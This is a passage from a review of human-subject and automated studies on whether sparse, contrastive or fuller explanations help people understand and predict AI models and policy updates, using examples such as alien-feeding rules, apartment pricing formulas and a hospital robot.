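The exclusions limit the results further. Narayanan and colleagues note that their findings may hold only for people who are comfortable with such a task, and that real users would probably get more training. But 41% of recruits could not reliably read a decision tree after instructions and two attempts, which suggests that decision trees may be a poor way to inform the general public.

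People may also be able to follow a tree without understanding the policy. In the first round, the researchers asked people to describe Bob's general strategy in a sentence or two. They dropped the question because it seemed ill-specified even to people who otherwise did well.

### Asking people what they prefer

In an earlier study, *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) asked people directly which explanations helped them. Their agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of right and then up. The method turns the suggested route into a second policy by adding a bonus to the agent's learned value for each suggested action. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the second policy gradually returns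 to the agent's usual behaviour. The method then simulates both policies and lists the outcomes that only the agent's own policy produces.

The same method could describe an update if the old policy replaced the user's suggestion. But a one-sided list would leave out whatever the agent stopped doing. For the hospital robot, it would include the new chime but not that the lights no longer flash. Van der Waa and colleagues also propose a longer version that lists the differences in both directions, which would include both changes.

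Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which one better helped them understand the agent. Participants then named the properties behind their choices. They preferred explanations of the whole strategy to explanations of single actions, and ample information to little. Some of the examples were contrastive and others listed all the consequences, but the paper doesn't report which kind people preferred. The researchers caution that the best next action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explanations of single actions may have seemed trivial.

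Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, found a similar preference for detail in a larger survey. They had 698 people rank six kinds of explanation for decisions such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis. Overall, people ranked the complete explanation highest on every measure, including trust and usefulness. The exception most relevant to updates was a driving app that predicted a late arrival. People rated an explanation that compared the trip with their usual one about as highly as the complete explanation, perhaps because most people know their usual trip well.

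Neither survey measured whether people could predict anything, and people can prefer explanations that help them predict less well. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023), people predicted a simulated car's actions more accurately from decision trees than from text, yet they rated the text as more usable. In the maze, at least, the ratings and response times mostly agreed.

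### Contrast with what the reader expects

Later researchers have extended the question to other kinds of contrast. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. These agents explain single actions, not whole policies. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. Asked why, it gives six factors in its full answer. Asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives two: it had a card, and it preferred using its own. In 1,000 randomly generated programs, the typical contrastive answer stopped growing once the full answer had more than about ten factors.

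Winikoff then showed people the decisions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Of 161 responses, 104 remained after checks for attention and consistency. Median trust on a five-point scale was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones (3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone). But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. The full explanations may therefore have lowered trust more than the contrastive ones raised it. Both systems behaved well throughout, so the study can't show whether contrastive explanations would make people trust a bad system too much.

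When people compared the explanations side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others. Winikoff suggests that contrastive explanations fail when they refer to an alternative the reader never considered. In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one covered only why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped, which is probably what people wanted to know. An explanation of a policy update could have the same problem if the reader has forgotten the old policy or never noticed it.

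In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested the choice of alternative more directly. In their experiment, 628 people picked exercises for fictional characters, and most groups had advice from a simulated AI. One group read only the reasons for the AI's suggestion. Another read how the suggestion compared with the exercise that a model of human choices predicted most people would pick. When both groups later worked without the AI, the second chose correctly 47% of the time and the first 39%. A third group, which read a comparison with a random exercise, chose correctly 41% of the time, though the difference between the second and third groups was not quite significant (p = 0.09).

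People learned something about exercise from the contrast, but it did not help them catch the AI's mistakes. When the advice was wrong, both groups followed it 58% of the time, perhaps partly because the alternative was even worse. Accuracy while using the advice was 56% with the contrast and 58% without it, not a significant difference. As in the maze, this doesn't show that the two groups were equally accurate, since the confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.39 standard deviations to a gain of 0.10.

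These explanations also named the alternative, so nobody had to recall it. A description of an update can do the same wherever something changed, as in "steer round instead of waiting". Demonstrations can do it by showing both policies in action, and people in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) judged updates more accurately when they saw the most informative differences. Where nothing changed, readers told "same as before" must still rely on what they remember of the old policy.

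## Whether shorter rule lists and formulas help people

The maze experiment couldn't isolate the effect of length, because its small and large trees described different policies. Other experiments have varied length more directly, mostly with models that take in one case, give one answer and stop. Participants didn't have to learn about an update or remember an earlier version of the model. The experiments are still relevant because anyone who writes a sparse explanation has to decide which kind of length to cut, and they measured how several kinds affect readers.

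### Rules for feeding aliens

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested people on *decision sets*, which are lists of independent rules that each link a condition to acceptable answers. Some participants read rules about what an alien likes to eat, such as "if it is raining and the alien is sleepy, dairy or grains". Others read rules about which drugs treat an alien's symptoms. The researchers chose aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge of food or medicine. An on-screen glossary listed the foods or drugs in each category.

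Every question gave three facts about an alien. In simulation questions, participants chose a food or drug that would suit it. In verification questions, they checked a suggested meal or prescription against the rules. In counterfactual questions, they said whether changing one of the facts would change the result of that check.

The researchers varied one kind of length per experiment:

- Size: the list had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each answer.
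- Concepts: the list used 1, 3 or 5 intermediate concepts, either named or written out.
- Repetition: the facts about the alien each appeared in the rules 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

A concept here is a combination of conditions that can recur in the list. The list can repeat the full combination each time, as in "if the alien is cold or tired, and it is raining, dairy". Or it can define a name on a separate line ("weak: cold or tired") and then use that name, as in "if the alien is weak and it is raining, dairy".

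Lage and colleagues ran each of their three experiments twice, once with food and once with drugs, recruiting 150 people from Mechanical Turk each time. They kept 367 of the 900 recruits and excluded the rest, nearly all for failing the practice questions.

### What a line costs and what a concept costs

The main measure was the time people took over questions they answered correctly:

| Change to the decision set | Extra seconds, drugs | Extra seconds, recipes | Significant |
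|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 | Drugs only |
| One more term in each answer | 2.4 | 1.6 | Drugs only |
| One more concept | 6.0 | 5.9 | Both |
| Concepts named, not written out | 13.0 | 7.9 | Both |
| One more repetition of the facts | 1.9 | 0.9 | Neither |

Lage and colleagues ran 66 tests, so a p-value had to be below about 0.0008 to count as significant. They write that size had a significant effect only for recipes, but their table shows a significant effect only for drugs, where the p-value for the number of lines is 0.00001, compared with 0.003 for recipes. Three of their other statements about the two domains contradict the table in the same way, so somebody probably swapped the labels. The discrepancy hardly matters, because every effect listed above has the same direction in both domains.

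Adding one concept slowed readers about as much as adding five or six lines. The researchers conclude that developers should limit concepts first, then size, and worry least about repetition. That would change priorities, since machine learning researchers have often trained decision sets to avoid overlap between rules.

The design of the experiments explains part of the gap between concepts and lines. In a longer report on the same work, Lage and colleagues note that readers had to work through every concept to reach the answer. The facts about the alien appeared three times each however many lines the list had, so a longer list mainly added terms that readers could skip. The six seconds for each extra concept is therefore roughly the time readers took to work something out, while the one second for each extra line is roughly the time they took to skim past it. Each extra line would presumably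 have added more time if it had mattered to the answer.

The case for ignoring repetition is weaker than it looks. Each extra repetition added about as much time as an extra line, but the estimate for repetition was much less precise, with rough 95% confidence intervals of −1 to 5 seconds for drugs and −1.5 to 3 seconds for recipes. The researchers also added at most three repetitions but up to eight lines, which makes the total effect of repetition look smaller.

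Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to save time, so the slowdown of 8 to 13 seconds surprised them. Each name added a line to the list, but at about one second per line, the added lines explain only about 3 seconds of the slowdown. Readers also had to find the definition, and a name appeared only twice in the rules, so it had little chance to save them time. The researchers suggest testing names that are familiar or that a list uses more often.

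Short contrastive trees did not save people time in the maze, perhaps partly because "same as before" is also a name for something defined elsewhere, and such names take extra time to use. The comparison is loose, because people in the maze had practised Alice's rule, whereas the aliens' concepts were new in each question.

### Harder questions

None of the kinds of length significantly affected accuracy, probably because people put accuracy before speed, as instructed. The kind of question had a large effect. In the experiments on size, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, while going from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9 seconds. The odds of a correct answer were also four to six times lower for counterfactual questions. Someone who gets 90% of simulation questions right would therefore get 62% to 69% of counterfactual questions right, compared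 with 50% by guessing. Counterfactual questions significantly lowered accuracy in five of the six experiments.

The difficulty of counterfactual questions strengthens the case for contrastive explanations, which show where an update changes an action. Finding those changes by comparing two complete rule lists is much like answering a counterfactual question, except that the rules change instead of the facts. Lage and colleagues didn't test that comparison.

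People's difficulty ratings followed their response times. On a scale from 1 to 5, each line added 0.05 points, each concept about 0.2, and a counterfactual question about 1 in the experiments on size. Ratings might be an easy substitute for timing people, but Lage and colleagues warn that Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish faster, so they may rate slow questions as difficult simply because they dislike them.

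The exact figures are tentative because the estimated effect of each extra line rests on six decision sets, one written by hand for each combination of lengths. The analysis also included only people who could handle logical rules after a short tutorial. The effect on the other 59% of recruits is unknown, and length might well have affected their accuracy.

### Pricing apartments with two features or eight

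Even if short explanations save time, they may not lead to better decisions. The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in their final version from 2021, tested this with formulas instead of rules. The model with two features used this one:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added terms for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The researchers picked apartments for which both models gave the same price after rounding, except for one unusual apartment near the end. Every participant could see all eight features of each apartment, whichever model they had.

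In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the actual prices. They then went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A further group had no model at all. For the ten ordinary apartments, which sold for about $1.2 million on average, the mean results were:

| | Two features, shown | Eight features, shown | Two features, hidden | Eight features, hidden |
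|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's price | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 |
| Distance of own estimate from the model's price | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 |
| Error of own estimate | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 |

The top row is the best evidence in any of these studies that sparse explanations help. People who saw the short formula had about half the simulation error of people who saw the long one. People who saw the long formula did worse than those who saw no formula.

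The advantage did not extend to decisions. People who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than people given the long, hidden one (p = 0.5), and their own estimates were about equally accurate. The groups with a model did better than the group without one, whose average error was $331,000, but they would have done better still by copying the model's price. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave similar results.

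In a third experiment, about 1,000 people priced every apartment on their own, then saw the model's price and revised their estimates. The experiment measured reliance as *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the model's price that a person covers when revising. Someone who moves from $1 million to $1.2 million when the model's price is $1.4 million has a weight of 0.5. The average was 0.64 with the short visible formula and 0.60 with the long hidden one, again not a significant difference.

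When the short and long versions are combined, people in the third experiment gave more weight to models with visible formulas (p = 0.001), but people in the first experiment who saw the formulas ended up slightly further from the model (p = 0.02). Seeing a model's formula may therefore affect how much people rely on it, but not in a consistent direction.

People's reported trust didn't match their behaviour either. In the first experiment, people with the short visible formula were 0.25 points more confident in the model on a five-point scale than people with the long hidden one, but they followed the model's prices no more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

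### A visible formula and a missed mistake

The formula's obvious flaw is that it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even if the bathrooms leave little living space. The researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. They expected people who could see the formula to spot the flaw more easily.

People who could see the model's formula corrected its inflated prices less than people who couldn't. In the first experiment, they stayed about $37,000 closer to the inflated price, judging by the variances in the paper's appendix. That is a small effect, 0.19 standard deviations. In the second experiment, it was 0.34 standard deviations. The pattern also held for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 but which both models priced at $1.1 million or more. People without a model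 came closest to the actual price, and people with a visible formula made larger errors than people with a hidden one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two reasons. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's price still on the screen. Those who saw the short formula could work out that the model would give a very high price, so they guessed high, which may have pulled up their final estimate. Their better simulation would then have made them worse at verification. People who couldn't see the formula apparently assumed that the model would adjust for the strange layout, and guessed lower.

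The other reason is information overload, by which the researchers mean that detail on the screen draws attention away from the apartment, not that the formula fills up memory. In the third experiment, people looked at each apartment and priced it before seeing any model, and those with visible formulas corrected the mistakes as well as everyone else. This fits both reasons, since people had already paid attention to the layout and the number in view was their own earlier estimate.

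A fourth experiment, with 800 people, separated the two. Nobody had to guess the model's price, which removed the anchor, and half the participants saw a message that flagged the apartment as unusual. The researchers also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. People's average estimates were:

| Apartment | Model's price | Formula shown | Formula hidden | Formula shown, with message | Formula hidden, with message |
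|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people with a visible formula took about $70,000 off the model's price, compared with about $180,000 for people with a hidden formula. With the message, the two groups no longer differed significantly. So anchoring can't be the whole explanation, and a lack of attention to the layout probably accounts for much of the effect. The researchers didn't observe attention directly, for example through eye tracking or think-aloud reports.

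All the formulas in the fourth experiment had only two features, so short explanations can cause this problem too. Seeing three numbers on a screen was enough to distract people from noticing that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms. Likewise, a nurse who reads that the hospital robot now steers round people might correctly predict that it will swerve around a patient in its path, but fail to notice that the patient is attached to a drip stand.

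Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own judgement before showing them the model, and hiding the model's workings until somebody asks for them. Their experiments support the first and, less directly, the second, but they didn't test the third. They also point out that a visible formula has uses beyond these tasks, and they used one to find apartments that the model would overprice.

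### Fuller explanations of a music recommender

The apartment experiments measured predictions and prices, whereas studies that asked people to describe how a system works have tended to find that fuller explanations help more. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished two ways of simplifying an explanation, which are making it less *sound* and making it less *complete*. An explanation is sound to the extent that its contents are true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. Completeness in this sense comes in degrees, unlike completeness in the maze.

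Their system recommended songs. It found listeners with similar tastes, took other artists those listeners played, and used 100 decision trees to choose among the artists' songs. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs each, read explanations on paper and said why they thought the system had chosen each song. The researchers wrote four versions of the explanations:

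| Soundness | Completeness | Basis of the song explanation | Similar listeners shown | Diagram of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Some of the actual 100 trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | One simplified tree | 10 | No |
| High | Low | Some of the actual 100 trees | 5 | No |
| Low | High | A tree with a single question | 15 | Yes |

The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. Most people who read the medium version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to strike the best balance. Three of the four highest scorers had the fullest version. People who read the actual trees without the diagram also did badly. Those who saw the actual trees, with or without the diagram, expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail an average of 7.0 times each, compared with 3.3 for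 the others.

Simplifying the song explanation while keeping everything else had mixed results. People who read that version were the most positive about whether the explanations were worth the effort, but they included the three people who trusted the explanations least. One of them couldn't understand why the system kept referring to loudness and never to energy. The complaint was fair, because the real trees used both.

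This evidence is suggestive at most. Each version had four or five readers, and the researchers treated the study as qualitative. The scoring also favoured the fuller versions, since readers earned credit for describing how the system found artists, and only two versions included the diagram of that process. To some extent, then, the scores measured whether people could repeat what they had read, and nobody had to predict the next song.

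Still, the distinction between soundness and completeness is useful for updates. If the reader knows the old policy, a short list of changes can be both sound and complete. The explanations from Yao and colleagues' generator are incomplete when they omit the robot's new chime, and unsound when a learned condition covers states where nothing changed. Readers may not notice either problem. In the music study, people with the unsound version and people with the incomplete one both rated their explanations as slightly more sound than complete. Every participant also assumed at some point that the system used information it didn't have, such as the tone of a singer's voice, although they all had a full list of its inputs.

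### Understanding a tank and predicting it

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations of an agent trained by reinforcement learning to control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each decision, the agent must attack an object in one of four parts of the map. It gains points for damaging enemies, loses points for damage to itself or its allies, and carries its remaining health over to the next map.

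The researchers recruited 124 people who had never studied AI and asked them to predict the agent's target in each of 14 decisions. After each prediction, people saw the agent's choice and, in three of the four groups, an explanation. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the objects that most affected the agent's estimates. Another saw reward bars, which split the points the agent expected from each possible target into six types, such as damage to enemy forts. A third group saw both, and the fourth saw neither.

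At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions. The researchers graded the descriptions mainly on four facts, including that the agent tries to maximise its score and that it attacks enemies rather than friends. People who had seen both explanations scored about 0.75 standard deviations higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005).

Some of what participants learned would be hard to put in a list of actions. Eight of them, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy losses from hitting its own allies, even when it was about to attack an enemy. The flaw was real and came from training, when the agent sometimes attacked friends at random in order to explore. Its estimates still included those losses after the exploration had stopped. The agent appeared never to attack a friend if it had another option, so even a complete description of its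 actions would probably not have exposed the flaw.

Better understanding did not reliably produce better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. At four others, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. No group improved over the 14 decisions.

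One of the three bad decisions shows how extra information could mislead. A person who had seen both explanations reasoned that the agent considers its own health, then looks for enemies, and prefers enemies with more health. This matches the designers' account of how the agent should behave, but it led them to predict the wrong target. Someone without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Any explanation that reduces a policy to a few broad tendencies risks being accurate in general but wrong in a particular state.

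I would not put much weight on the count of three, though. Even if the explanations had no effect on prediction, there would be about a one in ten chance that the same two groups came last and first in at least three of the 14 decisions.

The evidence on effort is more consistent. At every decision, seeing both maps and bars increased the time people took by more than the sum of what each added alone. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, also reports a disproportionately high mental workload in this group, measured with a standard questionnaire.

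These results don't directly contradict those on apartments, because reward bars and saliency maps add information about an agent's reasons, whereas the longer apartment formula added terms to a calculation. People needed the reasons to describe the agent, but the reasons were extra material to read when predicting its next move. Someone who wants to verify an update might therefore need a fuller explanation than someone who only needs to predict what the agent will do next.

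### From one answer to a whole trip

Finding the right rule for one state of the hospital robot is much like finding the right rule for one alien, so some of the advice for writers should carry over to policies. To say that the robot now steers round people, beds and trolleys, a writer should probably list all three rather than define a new term, such as "obstruction", that only one rule uses. An extra line that readers can skip adds little work for them. If the new action is risky in unusual states, the explanation should point those states out, because readers may not notice them on their own.

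The measured slowdowns probably don't carry over to a nurse's work. Lage and colleagues told people that every question was about a different alien, so that they wouldn't learn from one question to the next. A nurse who used the same list of changes for months would soon know it by heart, and its length would then hardly matter. But participants in the study could take as long as they liked, while a nurse may have two seconds to check the list, so a longer list could reduce accuracy instead of speed.

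Small errors also compound when someone predicts a whole trip. Someone who predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 20 steps right on only 36% of trips. In practice the robot mostly drives on, so errors will cluster at the few steps where it does something else, but an update is likely to change those steps.

Counterfactual questions should become even harder, because changing one of the robot's actions can affect the rest of its trip, whereas changing one fact about an alien changes at most one answer. If the robot had waited for a visitor instead of steering round, it would have reached the next doorway three steps later, when somebody else might have been standing there. The reader would have to simulate the rest of the trip twice, and a rule list doesn't include other people's movements. Even in the tank game, where each choice affected the agent's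 health on the next map, people predicted one choice at a time and learned its outcome before predicting the next.

Warnings about unusual cases are also harder to provide for a policy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect such cases, which is feasible for apartments because the first model's price predictions don't affect which apartments come up for sale. But a policy's actions affect which states come up, so an updated robot may get into situations that were rare or absent under the old policy, such as being halfway round a bed when its battery runs low. Records of the old robot would contain few or no examples of these states, so developers would have to run the new policy, at least in simulation, to find out which warnings its users need.

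## Scores that stand in for human readers

Experiments so far have needed dozens or hundreds of participants to compare a few explanations. A developer who updates an agent every week can't run an experiment each time, so researchers have looked for scores that a computer can calculate instead. The budget κ, which counts changed actions, is one such score. Some other scores measure how hard a policy is to run, and others come from a simulated reader. Researchers have compared some of these scores with human results, but never for an explanation of an update.

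### Timing a program instead of a person

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, score a policy by how long a computer takes to run it and how much space it takes up. They start with neural networks that already perform well and *distil* each one into a simpler policy that imitates it. As the simple policy acts, the network labels each state the policy reaches with the action the network would have taken there. A learning algorithm then refits the simple policy to all the labels so far. Training the simple policy only on the network's own runs worked less well, probably because the policy then reaches states it has no examples for.

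This produced about 40,000 policies for tasks ranging from balancing a pole to playing Atari games. The policies were decision trees, "oblique" trees whose tests combine several features, linear formulas and small neural networks.

The researchers then *unfold* each policy by rewriting it as a plain Python program that carries out every operation in sequence. In one task, a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. The unfolded linear policy computes three weighted sums of the car's position and speed and picks the action with the largest sum. Unfolding matters because ready-made software hides these steps, and before unfolding, policies of the same type got nearly the same score whatever their size.

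Running time per action stands in for the effort of working out one decision, and size in bytes for the effort of reading the whole policy. The two measures can rank policies differently because a decision follows only one path through a tree but uses nearly all of a network's weights. Trees run faster than networks, but some networks are smaller in bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters.

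Kohler and colleagues didn't test their scores on people. They argue that the scores agree with earlier user studies, which found that people understood trees more easily than models made of equations, and that a tree's size affected how easy it was to understand. Trees do score better than networks on running time. But the result for size matches only an argument in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, not an experiment. The researchers also cited the same user studies to justify unfolding, so some of the agreement comes from how they designed the method.

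There are good reasons to expect scores and readers to disagree elsewhere. People take longer to multiply a speed by −30.83 than to compare two numbers, while a processor does both about equally fast. A byte count may favour naming a repeated condition, even though this slowed readers down in the alien experiments. Kohler and colleagues also left out sparsity in linear policies and networks, so their results don't show whether setting most weights to zero would help.

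Contrastive explanations are especially hard to score this way. If a programmer replaces "same as before" with the old policy, the text becomes a complete explanation again. If the program stops at "same as before", the score leaves out the effort of recalling the old policy. In the maze, a small contrastive tree would then score better than a large complete one, and two large trees would score about the same, but people's response times matched neither prediction.

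### Fifty people and one tree

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) tested whether people could predict the choices of a distilled policy. Their method compresses each screen of a video game into 16 numbers and fits a simple policy to a trained agent's choices. They showed 50 people a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and four game states, and asked which action the tree would choose in each state. They recorded accuracy and response time, then asked people to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

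The paper concludes that the method preserves human comprehension and trust, but the study had no comparison group that read a different explanation or predicted the agent's behaviour without one. The method section describes another trust task, in which people would watch paired clips of the original and simplified agents and rate both, but the reported study has only the single overall rating. The results appear as charts, and the text doesn't state the accuracy, average time or average rating.

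The questions don't fit the published tree either. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, all but one of them in the hundreds or thousands, while the tree's first test is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Even if the numbering is off by one, the next test uses feature 7, and the questions give no value for it. The questions may come from an earlier version of the tree.

The printed tree is also cut to three levels for legibility, whereas the reported game scores come from the full tree. This can make a policy look both readable and capable when those qualities come from different versions of it. The 16 numbers have no stated meaning, so a reader could correctly trace the path to "action 7" without learning anything about ghosts.

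Simulating a distilled policy is only useful if the policy behaves like the agent. Researchers usually measure this as the share of states where the two agree, but Qian and colleagues found that this score can be misleading too. In a game about landing a spacecraft, a tree agreed with one agent in 78% of states but earned 46% of the agent's return, while a formula-based policy agreed in 73% of states and earned 198% of the return. A person who simulated the tree perfectly would still mispredict the agent in 22% of states and would badly underestimate how well it lands.

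### A model of memory and effort

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, simulate the reader's reasoning. They first watched 24 students use explanations of an AI that classified mushrooms or wines from six measurements. Some explanations were decision trees ("rules") and others gave a number to multiply each measurement by ("weights"). The students used seven strategies. To predict the AI's answer, they followed the tree, did rough arithmetic, or judged by which measurements looked high. To change its answer, they reversed the arithmetic or the rough judgement, moved a measurement across a threshold in the tree, or repeated an earlier change.

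The researchers built these strategies into a computer model called CoXAM. Each remembered fact, such as a threshold, has an activation:

activation = ln(Σ tⱼ^(−1/2)) − mismatches + noise

Here tⱼ is the time since the fact's j-th use, and mismatches are differences between the fact and what the reader is trying to recall. The model retrieves the fact only if its activation exceeds a threshold. A use 400 seconds ago counts half as much as one 100 seconds ago, so a rule's activation falls with time and rises with practice. CoXAM learns to choose strategies with a high value, defined as the probability of success minus a penalty for the time taken.

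Rawshan and colleagues compared it with 340 people, who each made 40 predictions and then tried 40 times to change the AI's answer. For mushrooms, people with rules predicted 78.7% of answers correctly when they could see the tree and 63.9% when they had to remember it. For wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. People with weights did about equally well either way. This matters for contrastive explanations because an old policy the size of these trees might be much harder to remember than Alice's rule in the maze.

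Across 12 conditions, CoXAM's average accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 with people's for predictions and 0.72 for changing the AI's answer. However, the researchers had tuned the model to each person's answers in those same trials, so the result shows that CoXAM can imitate the people it was tuned on, but not how well it would predict new people reading a new explanation.

CoXAM's fit to individual answers is also modest. The reported scores imply that it typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Assuming instead that people follow the tree with occasional slips gave a worse fit, about 51% for wine.

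The study provides little evidence about explanation length. The researchers varied the depth of the tree (two or three levels) and the number of factors (three or six), but neither had a significant effect on people, so CoXAM had no clear effect to reproduce. They also did not try to match response times precisely, though most of the differences in the maze and alien experiments were in how long people took. They recommend using CoXAM to form hypotheses and spot likely misreadings before a user study.

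### Training explanations against simulated people

With enough human decisions, a developer can train a simulator of human readers directly, without a theory of how people reason. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, asked volunteers whether short posts came from a person or an AI. Each post came with hints written by a language model, such as "look for em dashes". The volunteers made 21,263 decisions, of which 51.3% were correct, about the same as guessing.

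They then trained five small neural networks to predict the probability that a person would answer "AI", given the post and the hints. On new posts, this simulator picked the more helpful of two sets of hints 64.1% of the time, counting ties as half right. Each set's helpfulness was measured from only about four human decisions, so even a perfect simulator would have scored well below 100%.

Next, they trained a language model to write hints that scored well with the simulator. The reward was the logarithm of the predicted probability that a person would answer correctly, minus small penalties for length and for diverging from the original model. In a new experiment, people with these hints answered correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for people who saw only the posts.

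Shu and colleagues also used 11,774 trials from this experiment to check the simulator on four kinds of trained hints:

| Hints trained to improve | Predicted human accuracy | Actual human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human decisions | 71.2% | 63.7% |
| Simulated decisions of a language model | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| The language model's own detection of AI text | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| People's ratings of the hints | 51.4% | 54.3% |

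The researchers split the trials by kind of hint and by whether a person or an AI had written the post. Across these groups, the simulator's predicted share of "human" answers was off by an average of 4.5 percentage points. It most overestimated the benefit of the hints trained to score well on it, predicting that they would beat the next best kind by 16.1 points when the real advantage was 8.6. Training against any imperfect score tends to produce such overestimates, because it finds explanations that exploit the score's mistakes along with those that really help.

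The simulator identified the best hints, so it was useful for choosing what to test. But it predicted poorly how much the hints would help, which a hospital would need to know before relying on an explanation.

In the second row of the table, a language model made the decisions instead of people. Given the original hints, it was right 76.4% of the time, far above the volunteers' 51.3%. Hints trained on its decisions helped people much less. The model could probably recognise AI text without help, so its answers were a poor guide to what a person would need.

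In all of this, people judged posts rather than predicting a policy's behaviour. A hint can raise their accuracy just by suggesting the right answer, even if they learn nothing they could apply to another post.

### Explanations that have to work for other questions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a score that does require this, called *counterfactual simulatability*. Suppose a language model answers that eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model would also answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

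A language model writes related questions, and readers decide which answer, if any, the explanation implies. The score has two parts:

- *Precision* is the share of the questions readers could answer on which they matched the model.
- *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so an explanation scores higher if it covers a wider variety.

On yes-or-no questions, explanations by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had a precision of 81% to 84%. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (correlation of 0.01).

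Precision excludes the questions that readers couldn't answer, about 41% of the total, so a vague explanation can score well. A contrastive explanation avoids this problem if readers know the old policy and assume it still applies wherever the explanation mentions no change, because they can then predict an action in every state. If the explanation omits the hospital robot's new chime, for example, readers will predict flashing lights at every doorway, and precision will fall as it should.

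Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as the reader. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.49, and people's agreement with each other was 0.50. On questions about which of two replies a model would prefer, the figures were 0.30 and 0.27. GPT-4 thus agreed with people about as well as another person did, although this was a low standard on the second task, where people agreed little with each other.

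The original test doesn't measure how many answers readers could have guessed without the explanation. The protocol in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* therefore has the reader predict each answer twice, before and after seeing the explanation, and counts only the improvement. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the same two steps to both people and language models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used language models as readers and found that models' explanations of their own answers raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best explanations corrected about a third of the readers' mistakes.

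The baseline matters a lot when the reader is a language model, because a capable reader can solve the task itself and will match the model it is predicting whenever both are right. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), such readers scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the possible answers, without an explanation or any of the other model's answers. Explicitly telling the readers to simulate the other model generally lowered their scores.

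A language model could take the same shortcut with an explanation of a policy update. If asked what the new robot does when a person is in its way, the model might answer "steer round" because that is sensible. If that answer is correct, the explanation would get full marks even if it never mentioned steering.

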